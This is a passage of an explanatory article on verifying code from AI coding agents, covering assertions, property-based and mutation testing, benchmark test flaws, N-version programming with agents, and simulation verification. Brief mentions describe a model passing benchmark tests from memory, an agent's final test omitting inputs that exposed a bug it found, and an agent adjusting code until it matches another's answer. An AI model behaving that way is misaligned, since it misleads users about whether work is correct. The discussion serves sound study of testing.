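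| Properties hold on generated inputs | A general rule survived every input tried, often hundreds | Whoever stated the rule and described the valid inputs |
| A proof succeeds | The program meets its specification on every allowed input | Whoever wrote the formal specification |

### Assertions in the shop's program

The shop's records hold orders of 100 from A, 200 from B and 300 from C, and B's refund of 60, stored as a positive number. Looking up each customer's city shouldn't change the number of rows or the amount of money in them. An assertion, which stops the program when a condition is false, can check each of these:

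```
joined = orders.merge(customers, on="customer")

assert len(joined) == len(orders), "join changed the row count"
assert joined["amount"].sum() == orders["amount"].sum(), "join changed the total"
```

The customer table lists C twice, so `joined` has five rows while `orders` has four, and the program stops with "join changed the row count" instead of printing 320. Once someone deletes C's old address, both assertions pass.

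Checking the total catches errors that the row count misses. If the customer table listed C twice and left out A, the join would lose one row and gain another, so there would still be four rows, but the total would be 860 instead of 660. For amounts with decimals, the comparison needs a small tolerance, because rounding can make two correct totals differ slightly.

With the duplicate gone, the program prints 220, but the manager wanted 140. The assertions can't catch either of the remaining errors. The misread refund adds 60 to the total both before and after the join, so the program compares 660 with 660. The program takes the mean instead of the median after the join, when both assertions have already passed.

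The agent could also assert that every refund is negative, but an agent that thought of this would probably have subtracted the refund already. Comparing the revenue with a figure from outside the program is more useful. If the shop's bank records show takings of 540, the comparison would expose the error even if nobody suspected it.

### Contracts, and turning prose into conditions

A contract attaches conditions to a function, so they apply wherever a program calls it. For a function that adds cities to orders, the contract could require that the customer table list each customer once and that the function return exactly one row per order. In pandas, the library that performs the shop's join, adding `validate="many_to_one"` to the `merge` call enforces the first condition. Contracts also help locate faults. If the first condition fails, that points to the data or the calling code, while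 a failure of the second points to the function.

A postcondition is a statement that must be true of a function's result. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had language models write postconditions from English descriptions. One description asked for a function that removes duplicates from a list. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that appears more than once, which leaves [1, 3, 4]. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading. A programmer who sees both can notice the ambiguity and choose the one she meant.

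Both postconditions were weak, though. The one for keeping a single copy of each number required the output to contain as many distinct numbers as the input, so a function that returned the list unchanged would pass. The one for removing every repeated number required each number in the output to appear exactly once in the input, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

Endres and colleagues therefore measured whether a correct program satisfies the postcondition and what share of wrong programs the postcondition rejects. Every correct program satisfies the postcondition `True`, but so does every wrong one, so it rejects nothing. When GPT-4 was prompted to describe a function's whole behaviour, 63% of its postconditions were correct, and the correct ones rejected 85% of the wrong programs on average. When it was prompted for a simpler condition covering one aspect, 77%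 were correct, but they rejected only 52%.

The kind of condition also mattered. Conditions on the type of the result, such as whether it is a whole number, rejected 14% of the wrong programs GPT-3.5 wrote for the problems, while equations for the result's value rejected 82%. Type conditions were the most common kind, appearing in 47% of the postconditions that Endres and colleagues read. Passing a long list of assertions can therefore be weak evidence that a program is right.

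These were short exercises and the models are old, but the postconditions also caught 64 past bugs in real Java projects. One bug was in a function that reversed a line's direction but kept only about ten digits of precision. GPT-4's postcondition required the new direction to be exactly opposite to the old one.

### Testing a rule on many inputs

A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe what a programmer has to supply: a property, which is the rule; a generator, which produces valid inputs; and an oracle, which checks the rule on each input and output. For a program f with a set of possible inputs X, the test looks for exceptions to this statement:

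```
for every x in X: if pre(x), then P(x, f(x))
```

Here, pre(x) means that x is an input the program should accept, and P is the property. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the test tries a sample.

Suppose the shop's program has a function, `average_spend`, that takes a list of customers' totals. The manager wants the median, so if there are at least three customers, adding 100 to the biggest spender's total shouldn't change the answer. With Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, the test might be:

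```
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 1000), min_size=3))
def test_biggest_spender(totals):
    totals = sorted(totals)
    changed = totals[:-1] + [totals[-1] + 100]
    assert average_spend(changed) == average_spend(totals)
```

The line starting with `@given` is the generator, which produces lists of at least three whole numbers, and the final assertion is the oracle. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If `average_spend` calculates a mean, the test might fail on [412, 7, 953, 88]. Hypothesis then shrinks the failing case by trying shorter lists and smaller numbers and keeping those that still fail. It should end at [0, 0, 0], which is simple enough for a person to check mentally. Adding 100 to one total raises the mean from 0 to 33.3 but leaves the median at 0.

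This test catches the wrong statistic, which the join assertions couldn't. But it works only because someone knew that the manager wanted the median. An agent that took "average" to mean the mean would have no reason to write it.

### Checking code when nobody knows the answer

The biggest-spender test uses a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a change in the input must affect the output. Here the output must stay the same, so the tester doesn't need to know the right average. Similarly, sin(π − x) must equal sin(x), so a tester can check a sine function at any x without knowing the correct value. Such rules are useful for a new analysis, where nobody has an answer to compare with. Engineers also test simulators this way.

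Checking a relation catches only the programs that break it. Shuffling the customers shouldn't change their average spend, and converting pounds to pence should multiply it by 100. Both rules hold for the mean as well as the median, so neither would help the shop manager. Naziri and colleagues give a similar example of a weak property. A test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order will pass a function that loses some of the elements. The test also has to check that the output contains the same elements as the input.

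Some properties concern a single output. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent tested NumPy, Python's main numerical library, against the rule that random samples from the Wald distribution are never negative. NumPy sometimes returned negative samples because its calculation subtracted two nearly equal numbers and lost most of the accurate digits. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

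### How many reported bugs are real

Maaz and colleagues ran their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, ran the tests and judged whether each failure was a bug. It produced 984 bug reports. A model scored the reports, and the researchers set aside the lowest-scoring fifth and reviewed 50 of the rest, chosen at random. They judged 56% of the 50 to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of valid bugs runs from 42% to 70%. Of the 21 reports that got the top score under a later version of the scoring, 18 were valid.

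The agent couldn't always tell a bug from unusual but intended behaviour. It reported a bug in a function that calculates the date of Easter because the Julian calendar option returned dates that weren't Sundays. The maintainers said this was intended, because the Julian and Gregorian calendars differ, though they agreed it was confusing.

Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the PyTorch machine-learning library and the Clang compiler. They filed 180 bug reports with the maintainers. Forty-four of these duplicated reports that other people had filed too recently for the model to have seen in training. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136, fixed 23 of them and rejected three. The rest were still waiting for a response.

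Of the 180 reports, only 24 concerned crashes, uncaught errors or hangs, and the other 156 concerned silent errors. One silent error was in cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day starting on Sunday, so the job should never run on a Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules and compared it with cronie on randomly generated schedules. In one case, cronie's list of upcoming runs included midnight on a Monday.

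The three rejections understate how often the tests raised false alarms. Before filing any reports, the researchers had a model discard likely false alarms, then read and reproduced each remaining bug themselves. When they sampled 30 unfiltered failures from one set of runs, only 9 were real bugs. A failing property-based test may therefore point to a mistake in the test rather than in the program.

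A passing test can also miss a bug that the agent has already found. In one PyTorch session, the agent reported that a function failed when it had no dimensions to rearrange, but the agent's final test no longer generated such inputs, so someone who ran only that test would not see the failure.

### What examples still catch

Property-based tests, which generate their inputs, and tests built on hand-picked examples can each catch bugs the other misses, so one doesn't replace the other. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 short programs with known bugs in unusual cases. Each kind found the bug in 11 programs, and together they found it in 13.

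The property-based tests exposed how slow a Fibonacci function was because they ran it on inputs up to 100, while the example-based tests stopped at 35. For a function whose result depends on whether a number is prime, the generator produced only positive integers, so the property-based tests missed a bug at zero and below that the example-based tests caught. In two of the three programs whose bugs both kinds of test missed, neither kind used large enough numbers.

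Sixteen programs are too few to show which kind of test is better. The researchers also removed faulty tests before counting, including 48 of the 468 examples and 7 of the 146 property-based tests. Examples were probably wrong more often because their writer has to work out an exact output for each one. A user who didn't already know the right behaviour would have had trouble removing the faulty tests.

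### When code and checks share a misreading

Suppose the agent that treated the shop's refund as income also writes a property requiring that adding a refund raise revenue by the amount of the refund. The test could generate ten thousand refunds and pass on all of them. Running more tests won't reveal the error when the program and the property come from the same misunderstanding.

Showing a model faulty code before it writes the tests makes this more likely. Konstantinou (2026) reports in *On the risk of coding before testing* that tests written after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than tests written independently. The replication study *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) gives a Java example in which comparing two different types of text object always returns false, even when their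 text is the same. A test based on that code can treat false as the correct result.

Faulty tests can also damage correct programs. *BACE* (2026) describes coding systems that revise a program whenever it fails a model-written test. These systems may accept a wrong program because the tests are trivial, or make a correct program worse because a test's expected answer is wrong. According to the paper, some later systems stopped generating tests for this reason.

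Properties may be easier to get right than examples, because the writer needs only a rule and not the exact output. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses properties to improve code written by a language model. One agent writes a program. Another derives properties from the problem description, adds them to the program as assertions and generates inputs to try to break them. It then sends back the shortest failing input with the property it broke, and the first agent revises the program. The cycle runs up to five times.

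On 100 competition problems, a DeepSeek model wrote a correct program for 63% but checked solutions correctly 87% of the time. On a set of such problems, adding property checks cut silent wrong answers from 25.3% of programs to 12.6%. Half of the wrong programs now stopped with an assertion error, while the other half still satisfied every property. Using the errors to revise the programs raised the share that passed from 64.4% to 74.5%.

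The competition problems also come with a few examples of correct outputs, which many users can't provide, and the system discards any property that contradicts them. The shop manager could provide a similar example. If she says that an order of 200 with a refund of 60 leaves 140, the system will discard the property that refunds raise revenue.

He and colleagues also tried having a different model write the properties, which should make a shared misreading less likely. The success rate fell slightly, from 76.5% to 74.9% with one model and 76.1% with another. They take the small difference as evidence that properties avoid shared errors. But the replacement models may have been worse at writing properties, which could have cancelled out the benefit of their independence.

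### Planting faults to test the checks

A program that passes its checks may be correct, or the checks may be too weak to find its errors. Mutation testing helps to tell these apart. A tool makes copies of the program with small deliberate faults, called mutants, such as a minus sign changed to a plus. It then runs the checks on each copy. If a check fails, it has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is:

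```
mutants killed / (all mutants − mutants that behave like the original)
```

The subtraction is necessary because some changes, such as replacing `a + b` with `b + a` in ordinary arithmetic, make no difference to what the program does. According to *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023), no general method can identify every harmless mutant, so in practice the score is an estimate.

Suppose the shop's program is now correct and prints 140. Someone plants three faults in it, one at a time, and runs three of the checks discussed so far:

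| Planted fault | Join assertions | Biggest-spender property | Example with answer 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep C's old address | Killed | Survived | Survived |
| Add the refund | Survived | Survived | Killed |
| Use the mean | Survived | Killed | Killed |

The example misses the duplicate because doubling C's order leaves B in the middle. No check kills all three mutants alone, but together they do. The example kills two and the property only one, although property-based tests rank as the stronger kind of check in the table at the start of this section. The faults a check finds depend on its specification as well as on how many inputs it covers.

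Developers often measure tests by coverage instead, the share of the code that the tests execute. But a test can execute every line without checking any result. *Etna* (2026) presents a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, and it uses mutation testing because tests with higher coverage don't always find more bugs. Surviving mutants also show which checks are missing. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a system at Meta that prompts a language model to write better tests based on these mutants.

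Property-based tests can add little to the mutation score of hand-written tests. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), existing property-based tests for four modules killed only 3 of the 366 mutants that the hand-written tests had missed. There were far fewer property-based tests, however, and they did much more per test. One set of 13 originally killed 12 mutants, then 21 after the researchers changed what its expected results were based on. The paper's title refers to expected results that change along with the fault. For example, if a test calculates its expected answer with the same faulty function that it is checking, the expected and actual answers will always agree.

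*Teralizer* (2025) describes two assumptions behind mutation testing: real faults are small departures from a correct program, and tests that catch simple faults also catch complex ones. Language models' mistakes don't always fit these assumptions. In experiments by Endres and colleagues, postconditions rejected a smaller share of the errors a model made naturally than of all its errors, including those it made on purpose.

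A mutation score also can't reveal that the question was misread. If the shop's program adds refunds when it should subtract them, and its tests check for that wrong total, changing the plus to a minus corrects the program. The tests would then fail, which counts as killing the mutant and raises their score.

### When the tests are wrong

Even carefully reviewed tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repair tasks from which Mehta took 50, came from a review in which three experts read each of 1,699 tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a further audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them.

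In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail. One task was to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. The description of one task in SymPy, the symbolic mathematics library, covered a single missing root, but the tests came from a repair that fixed three issues. Another 5.1% of tasks had miscellaneous problems.

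The auditors chose tasks that a strong model found hard, so the rate is probably lower among the other 362. But 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is about 82, or 16% of the whole set, so some of the patches that Mehta counted as wrong may have been right.

Models can also pass narrow tests from memory. The tests for one task in Django, a web framework, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning shows it recalled the parameter from information about a later Django release.

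OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found roughly 30% of the tasks flawed and withdrew its recommendation.

### What a proof covers

Unlike testing, a formal proof covers every allowed input, including those that no generator would produce. It shows that a program meets a precise logical specification, and a small program can check each step. Writing the specification and the proof can take a lot of work. Endres and colleagues judged their postconditions with tests because establishing correctness for every legal input is difficult without formal verification tools and may need manual effort even with them. A proof also leaves open whether the specification is right. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be ordered, someone could prove that the function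 meets it even though the function loses elements. Similarly, a proof that `average_spend` always returns the mean would not give the manager the right number.

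## Does writing the program twice catch the errors?

The shop manager could ask a second agent to write the same program from scratch, and then she could compare the answers. If one agent reports 180, the mean, and the other reports 140, the median, she knows something is wrong even if she couldn't have written either program. But if both agents take "average" to mean the mean, both report 180, and comparing the answers won't reveal the mistake.

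N-version checking compares several programs written independently from one specification. It comes from N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978 to keep critical systems working despite faulty software. Separate teams each write a version, every version runs on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. N versions cost about N times as much as one, so few people outside safety-critical engineering tried it. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the idea again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

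The method's promise depends on versions failing independently. Suppose each version fails on 0.5% of inputs, or 5,000 in a million. If the failures are unrelated, two versions fail together on only 25 inputs in a million (0.005 × 0.005). A vote among three versions goes wrong when at least two fail, which would happen on about 75 inputs in a million.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this premise in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The program checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and returns 241 true-or-false results. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with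 each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student, before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. They compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

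Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when precision is limited. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and students at both universities made the common ones. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had already corrected based on an earlier experiment.

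The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the student with the most experience of real-time programming also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might still help, but by less than the theory predicted. Fifteen years later, in *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found clear evidence of some gain in reliability but no agreement on how much, and they considered the assumption of independence untenable.

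### Why separate programmers fail together

People who never speak to each other can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a specification, and let t(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If we pick two of these programs at random and run both on x, each fails with probability t(x), so both fail with probability t(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

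```
P(both fail) = E[t²] = p² + Var(t)
```

Here, p is the average failure rate of a single version, and p² is the rate at which both versions would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. Var(t), the variance of t, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. If difficulty varies, a failure by one version suggests that the input is hard, which makes the other version more likely to fail too.

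Suppose that half of all versions fail on each input in a certain 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. The true probability is 0.5² × 0.01 = 0.0025, a hundred times higher.

In the table below, a single version always fails on 5,000 inputs in a million, but the failures fall in different places.

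| Where versions fail | Two versions both fail, per million | Majority of three fails, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Every input is equally hard | 25 | 75 |
| 10% of versions fail on 5% of inputs | 500 | 1,400 |
| 50% of versions fail on 1% of inputs | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 80% of versions fail on 0.625% of inputs | 4,000 | 5,600 |

On hard inputs, a majority vote among three versions is no better than a single version when half of all versions fail, and worse when more than half fail. The manager's question could easily be one that most versions get wrong. If 80% of agents wrongly take "average" to mean the mean, one agent gives her the wrong number 80% of the time, and a majority of three gives it about 90% of the time.

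Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder case, in which no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail and a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A vote among five versions cuts the failure rate by a factor of about a hundred. If the versions failed independently, it would cut the rate by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. Eckhardt and Lee had to make up the share of versions that fail on each input, because nobody had measured it. Measuring this is especially hard for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need.

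In this model, all the programs come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that programmers develop by deliberately different methods. If programs written by method A fail on input x with probability tA(x), and those written by method B with probability tB(x), then:

```
P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(tA, tB)
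```

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose half of the method A programs fail on 1% of inputs, and half of the method B programs fail on a different 1%. An A program and a B program then never fail on the same input, which is better than if their failures were independent. The benefit therefore depends on the methods having different weak points, and two programs can look very different even when their methods share the same ones.

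### The experiment again, with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, received the original specification and ran 23 models between them. Each pairing of system and model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

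On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. This comparison understates the dependence, because a few bad versions raise the number of coincidences expected by chance. Among the 17 Rust programs, there were 419 coincident failures, compared with about 5 expected under independence.

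Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

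Ron and colleagues trace most of the faults to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle conditions, which ask whether points fit inside a circle, are hard but not ambiguous. The comparison of angles is a better example of ambiguity because the specification allows either of two formulations. They are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results near the threshold under the program's rule for comparing numbers. Knight and Leveson's students had also made errors with angles.

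### How much the voting helped

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and had each group vote. On average, a single version failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. They report that 11,844 groups never failed, and call the results the strongest evidence to date that the method is useful with coding agents.

These results are less impressive than they look. Because 27 of the 48 versions were perfect, 10,296 of the 11,844 flawless groups contained at least two perfect versions, which outvote the third member whatever it does. A randomly chosen group was flawless 68% of the time, compared with 56% for a single version. The worst version's 10,469 failures also account for more than half of the single-version average, which would fall to 173 failures without it.

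The published totals also show which failures the voting removed. They fit a simple pattern in which 18 versions fail on the same 419 inputs, presumably because of the circle mistake, two others share 10 failures, and every other failure occurs in only one version. This pattern reproduces both the number of flawless groups and the average of 131.

| Source of failures | Single version, average | Majority of three, average |
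|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| Everything else | 230 | Less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting eliminated nearly all the failures that occurred in only one version, but only about a sixth of those from the shared mistake. None of the Codex programs failed, so using any one of them would have been more reliable than voting among three randomly chosen programs. To know that in advance, a user would have needed a large set of inputs with known answers. The 200 acceptance tests wouldn't have been enough, since a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of showing up in them.

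### Twelve models and 224 problems

Both versions of the missile experiment used the same problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect on 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models attempted each problem in five languages, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared where the rest failed.

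On an average problem, 65.9% of program pairs failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest inputs a problem allows, the figure was 71.8%. The chance prediction is calculated as if every test were equally hard, so differences in difficulty could produce much of the effect even if the models don't reason alike. Eckhardt and Lee described this mechanism, which still limits voting.

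A single program had an average reliability of 0.88, counting a program as reliable only if it passed every test. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have improved reliability if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of that gain overall, but only 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Mixing languages helped a little, and varying the prompting strategy made hardly any difference.

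The best pair of models for voting, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Adding a weaker model to a strong one can make the result worse. Nogueira and colleagues didn't test the largest models, so today's best may share fewer faults. But contest problems have clear specifications, and models have much more room to misread a request like the shop manager's in the same way.

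Programs that fail on different inputs can also share a mistake. In one problem about how values are arranged on a grid, 34 partly correct programs had 16 different patterns of failure. The researchers read the code and found that most of these programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the layout. Comparing only the outputs would have made the errors look more varied than they were.

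### A vote or an alarm

Several versions of a program can also serve as an alarm. Software compares their outputs and, if they differ, stops and calls for a person or a backup instead of choosing one of the outputs. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the outputs of two programs differed.

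Treating disagreement between versions as an alarm can help even when a majority vote doesn't. Suppose that on 1% of inputs, half of all versions fail. A vote among three versions fails on 5,000 inputs in a million, the same as one version. The three versions disagree on 7,500 inputs and all fail together on only 1,250. Correctly resolving every disagreement would reduce the errors that get through by three quarters, while requiring someone to check less than 1% of the inputs.

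The agents' circle mistake shows a similar difference. On the 419 shared inputs, at least two versions were wrong in 31% of the groups of three, but all three were wrong in less than 5%.

These benefits depend on having someone to respond when the programs disagree. Eckhardt and Lee count even a detected failure as a failure, because they are concerned with critical systems that may have no safe way to stop. Most data analyses can wait an hour while someone finds out why two totals differ. That person has to investigate the cause, because just discarding the odd one out is the same as taking a majority vote.

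Treating disagreement between programs as an alarm also requires a tolerance for small differences. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, programs that did the same calculation in a different order gave slightly different results and appeared to have failed. A looser tolerance prevents such false alarms, but one that is too loose hides real errors. A disagreement also may not be an error, since AI analysts can make different but defensible choices about the same data.

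Two programs can agree and both be wrong. If the manager wants the median but 80% of agents take "average" to mean the mean, two agents chosen at random will both use the mean 64% of the time, both use the median 4% of the time, and disagree 32% of the time. When they agree, they are wrong in 64 cases out of 68, or 94%. The manager would be more confident in their answer than in a single agent's, which would be wrong only 80% of the time.

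Early work with language models used agreement mainly to choose among programs from a single model. CodeT, from 2022, had a model write both programs and tests, and favoured programs that passed the same tests as many others. MathPrompter, from 2023, had a model solve a word problem in several ways and checked whether the solutions agreed on random numbers before accepting an answer. PAL also used agreement when it improved its results by taking the most common answer of 40 programs. This method works when a model's wrong answers vary and its correct answers match, but not when the model makes the same misreading every time, as when Claude and GPT-5 both misread the Astropy bug in all ten of their attempts.

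### Nine seismic packages and one set of data

Scientific programs can disagree even when their authors implement the same published mathematics. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, which oil and gas companies use to search for deposits. Competing firms had developed the packages in secret, so the comparison needed no new programs. The packages typically had about 750,000 lines of code each, and every firm had a quality system and a written testing policy.

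All nine packages processed the same data, with settings fixed by a 46-page document. Hatton compared their results after each of 14 published algorithms. After reading in the data, the packages agreed to within about 0.001%, apart from subtle errors in two of them. By the end, agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one, so one package might give 3.14159 where another gave 3.4.

Some of the results had shifted by one or two time steps, a sign that a program had counted from the wrong position in a list. Hatton removed these shifts before measuring the remaining disagreement. He considered and rejected other explanations for it, and blamed software faults. An abstract from the same project, reproduced in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), reports that disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. It also reports that the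 differences weren't random, so averaging the nine results wouldn't reliably cancel them out.

The packages and programming practices are more than thirty years old, so these rates may not apply to current software. But every package had passed its own developers' tests, and running any one of them again would have given the same wrong digits. Only comparing the packages revealed the problem, and the comparison couldn't show which package was right, or whether any of them was.

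### What to vary besides the model

Using a different model to write the second program is worthwhile, but both 2026 studies suggest that it isn't enough. The second program should also differ from the first in the places where a shared mistake is likely.

The wording of the specification is one such place. If the first agent rewrites the manager's question as "calculate mean revenue per customer" and passes that on, every later version will calculate the mean. The second agent should start from the manager's own words, or from a separate statement of what she will use the number for. If she wants to know what a typical customer spends, the median is probably more suitable. Rewording alone may achieve little. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which one person wrote specifications in three different languages, and they considered these independent in syntax only. In another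 project, researchers compared two independent specifications before anyone wrote the programs. The manager could easily do this by asking two agents to state what they intend to calculate and reading both statements.

The second program can also use a different method. If the first joins tables and adds up the orders, the second could work from the payments each customer made. The duplicate address that inflates the first total wouldn't affect the second. The second program would have its own weak points, such as payments that arrive after the end of the month, but it would be unlikely to make the same error on the same orders.

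The second agent should also get its data separately, by loading the original records itself or using another source, such as the bank statement. If one agent cleans the sales records and two others analyse the cleaned file, a refund with the wrong sign will appear in both analyses. Likewise, an agent that rebuilds a published simulation, as in the robotised welding workshop case, reuses any wrong measurements in the publication.

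The versions need to stay separate during debugging. If the second agent can see the first one's answer, it may keep changing its program until the two match. Shared tests can have a similar but milder effect. Testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. Knight and Leveson gave each student's program a different set of acceptance tests so that a common test wouldn't filter out common faults.

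Finally, it helps to compare intermediate results as well as the final answer, as Hatton did after each algorithm. Two versions of the shop's program could both print the correct 140 even though one counted C's order twice. But if they also print how many rows they used, the row counts will differ, and the manager will know to look at the join.

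## How do engineers decide that a simulation can be trusted?

Hatton's comparison of nine seismic packages showed that they disagreed, but it didn't show which of them solved its equations correctly or whether those equations described the rock underground. Engineers treat these as separate questions. Verification is showing that the code solves the stated model correctly, and validation is showing that the model represents the real system well enough for the intended use. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, borrows a shorter version from earlier writers, in which verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations".

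### Why verification comes first

*Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) describes an early scheme from the Society for Computer Simulation that separates reality, a conceptual model (the equations, assumptions and starting conditions) and a computer model (the code). Verification compares the code with the conceptual model, while validation compares the code's results with reality.

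Not everyone defines verification and validation this way. The IEEE, an engineers' institute whose terms many software developers follow, defines verification as checking each stage of development against the requirements from the stage before, and validation as checking the finished program against its specific requirements. Under these definitions, developers can call a simulator validated without comparing its results with an experiment, if the requirements don't include that comparison. In 2006, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) defined code verification more narrowly, as determining that the code implements its numerical methods correctly and finding errors in the software.

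The order of verification and validation matters because two errors can cancel. Suppose a simulation predicts that a heated metal part will reach 60 degrees, and a thermometer reads 60. The equations leave out the heat that escapes through a clamp, which makes the prediction 5 degrees too high, but a coding mistake makes it 5 degrees too low. If the engineers fix the mistake, the prediction rises to 65 and no longer matches the thermometer, so they may be tempted to undo the fix. If they leave the mistake in and simulate a part without a clamp, the equations are right but the answer is 5 degrees too low. Oberkampf and Trucano therefore treat verification as the first step of validation.

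Some of the checking can happen before the code is finished. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, note simulation researcher Balci's view that verification and validation belong at every stage of a study. An engineer could notice the missing clamp by reading the conceptual model before anyone writes a program.

### Choosing the answer first

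Many simulations of physical systems solve differential equations, which describe how a quantity such as temperature varies in space and time. The code divides the object into a grid and replaces the equations with arithmetic that links neighbouring grid points. The result differs slightly from the exact solution, and this difference is called the discretisation error.

The traditional way to verify a simulation code is to run it on a problem with a known exact solution. These problems are often too simple to test the whole code. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, gives the example of fluid between two plates, one of them moving. The fluid's speed changes at a constant rate from one plate to the other, so the term in the equations that depends on the curvature of the speed is zero everywhere. A programmer could multiply that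 term by the wrong number and the code would still give the right answer.

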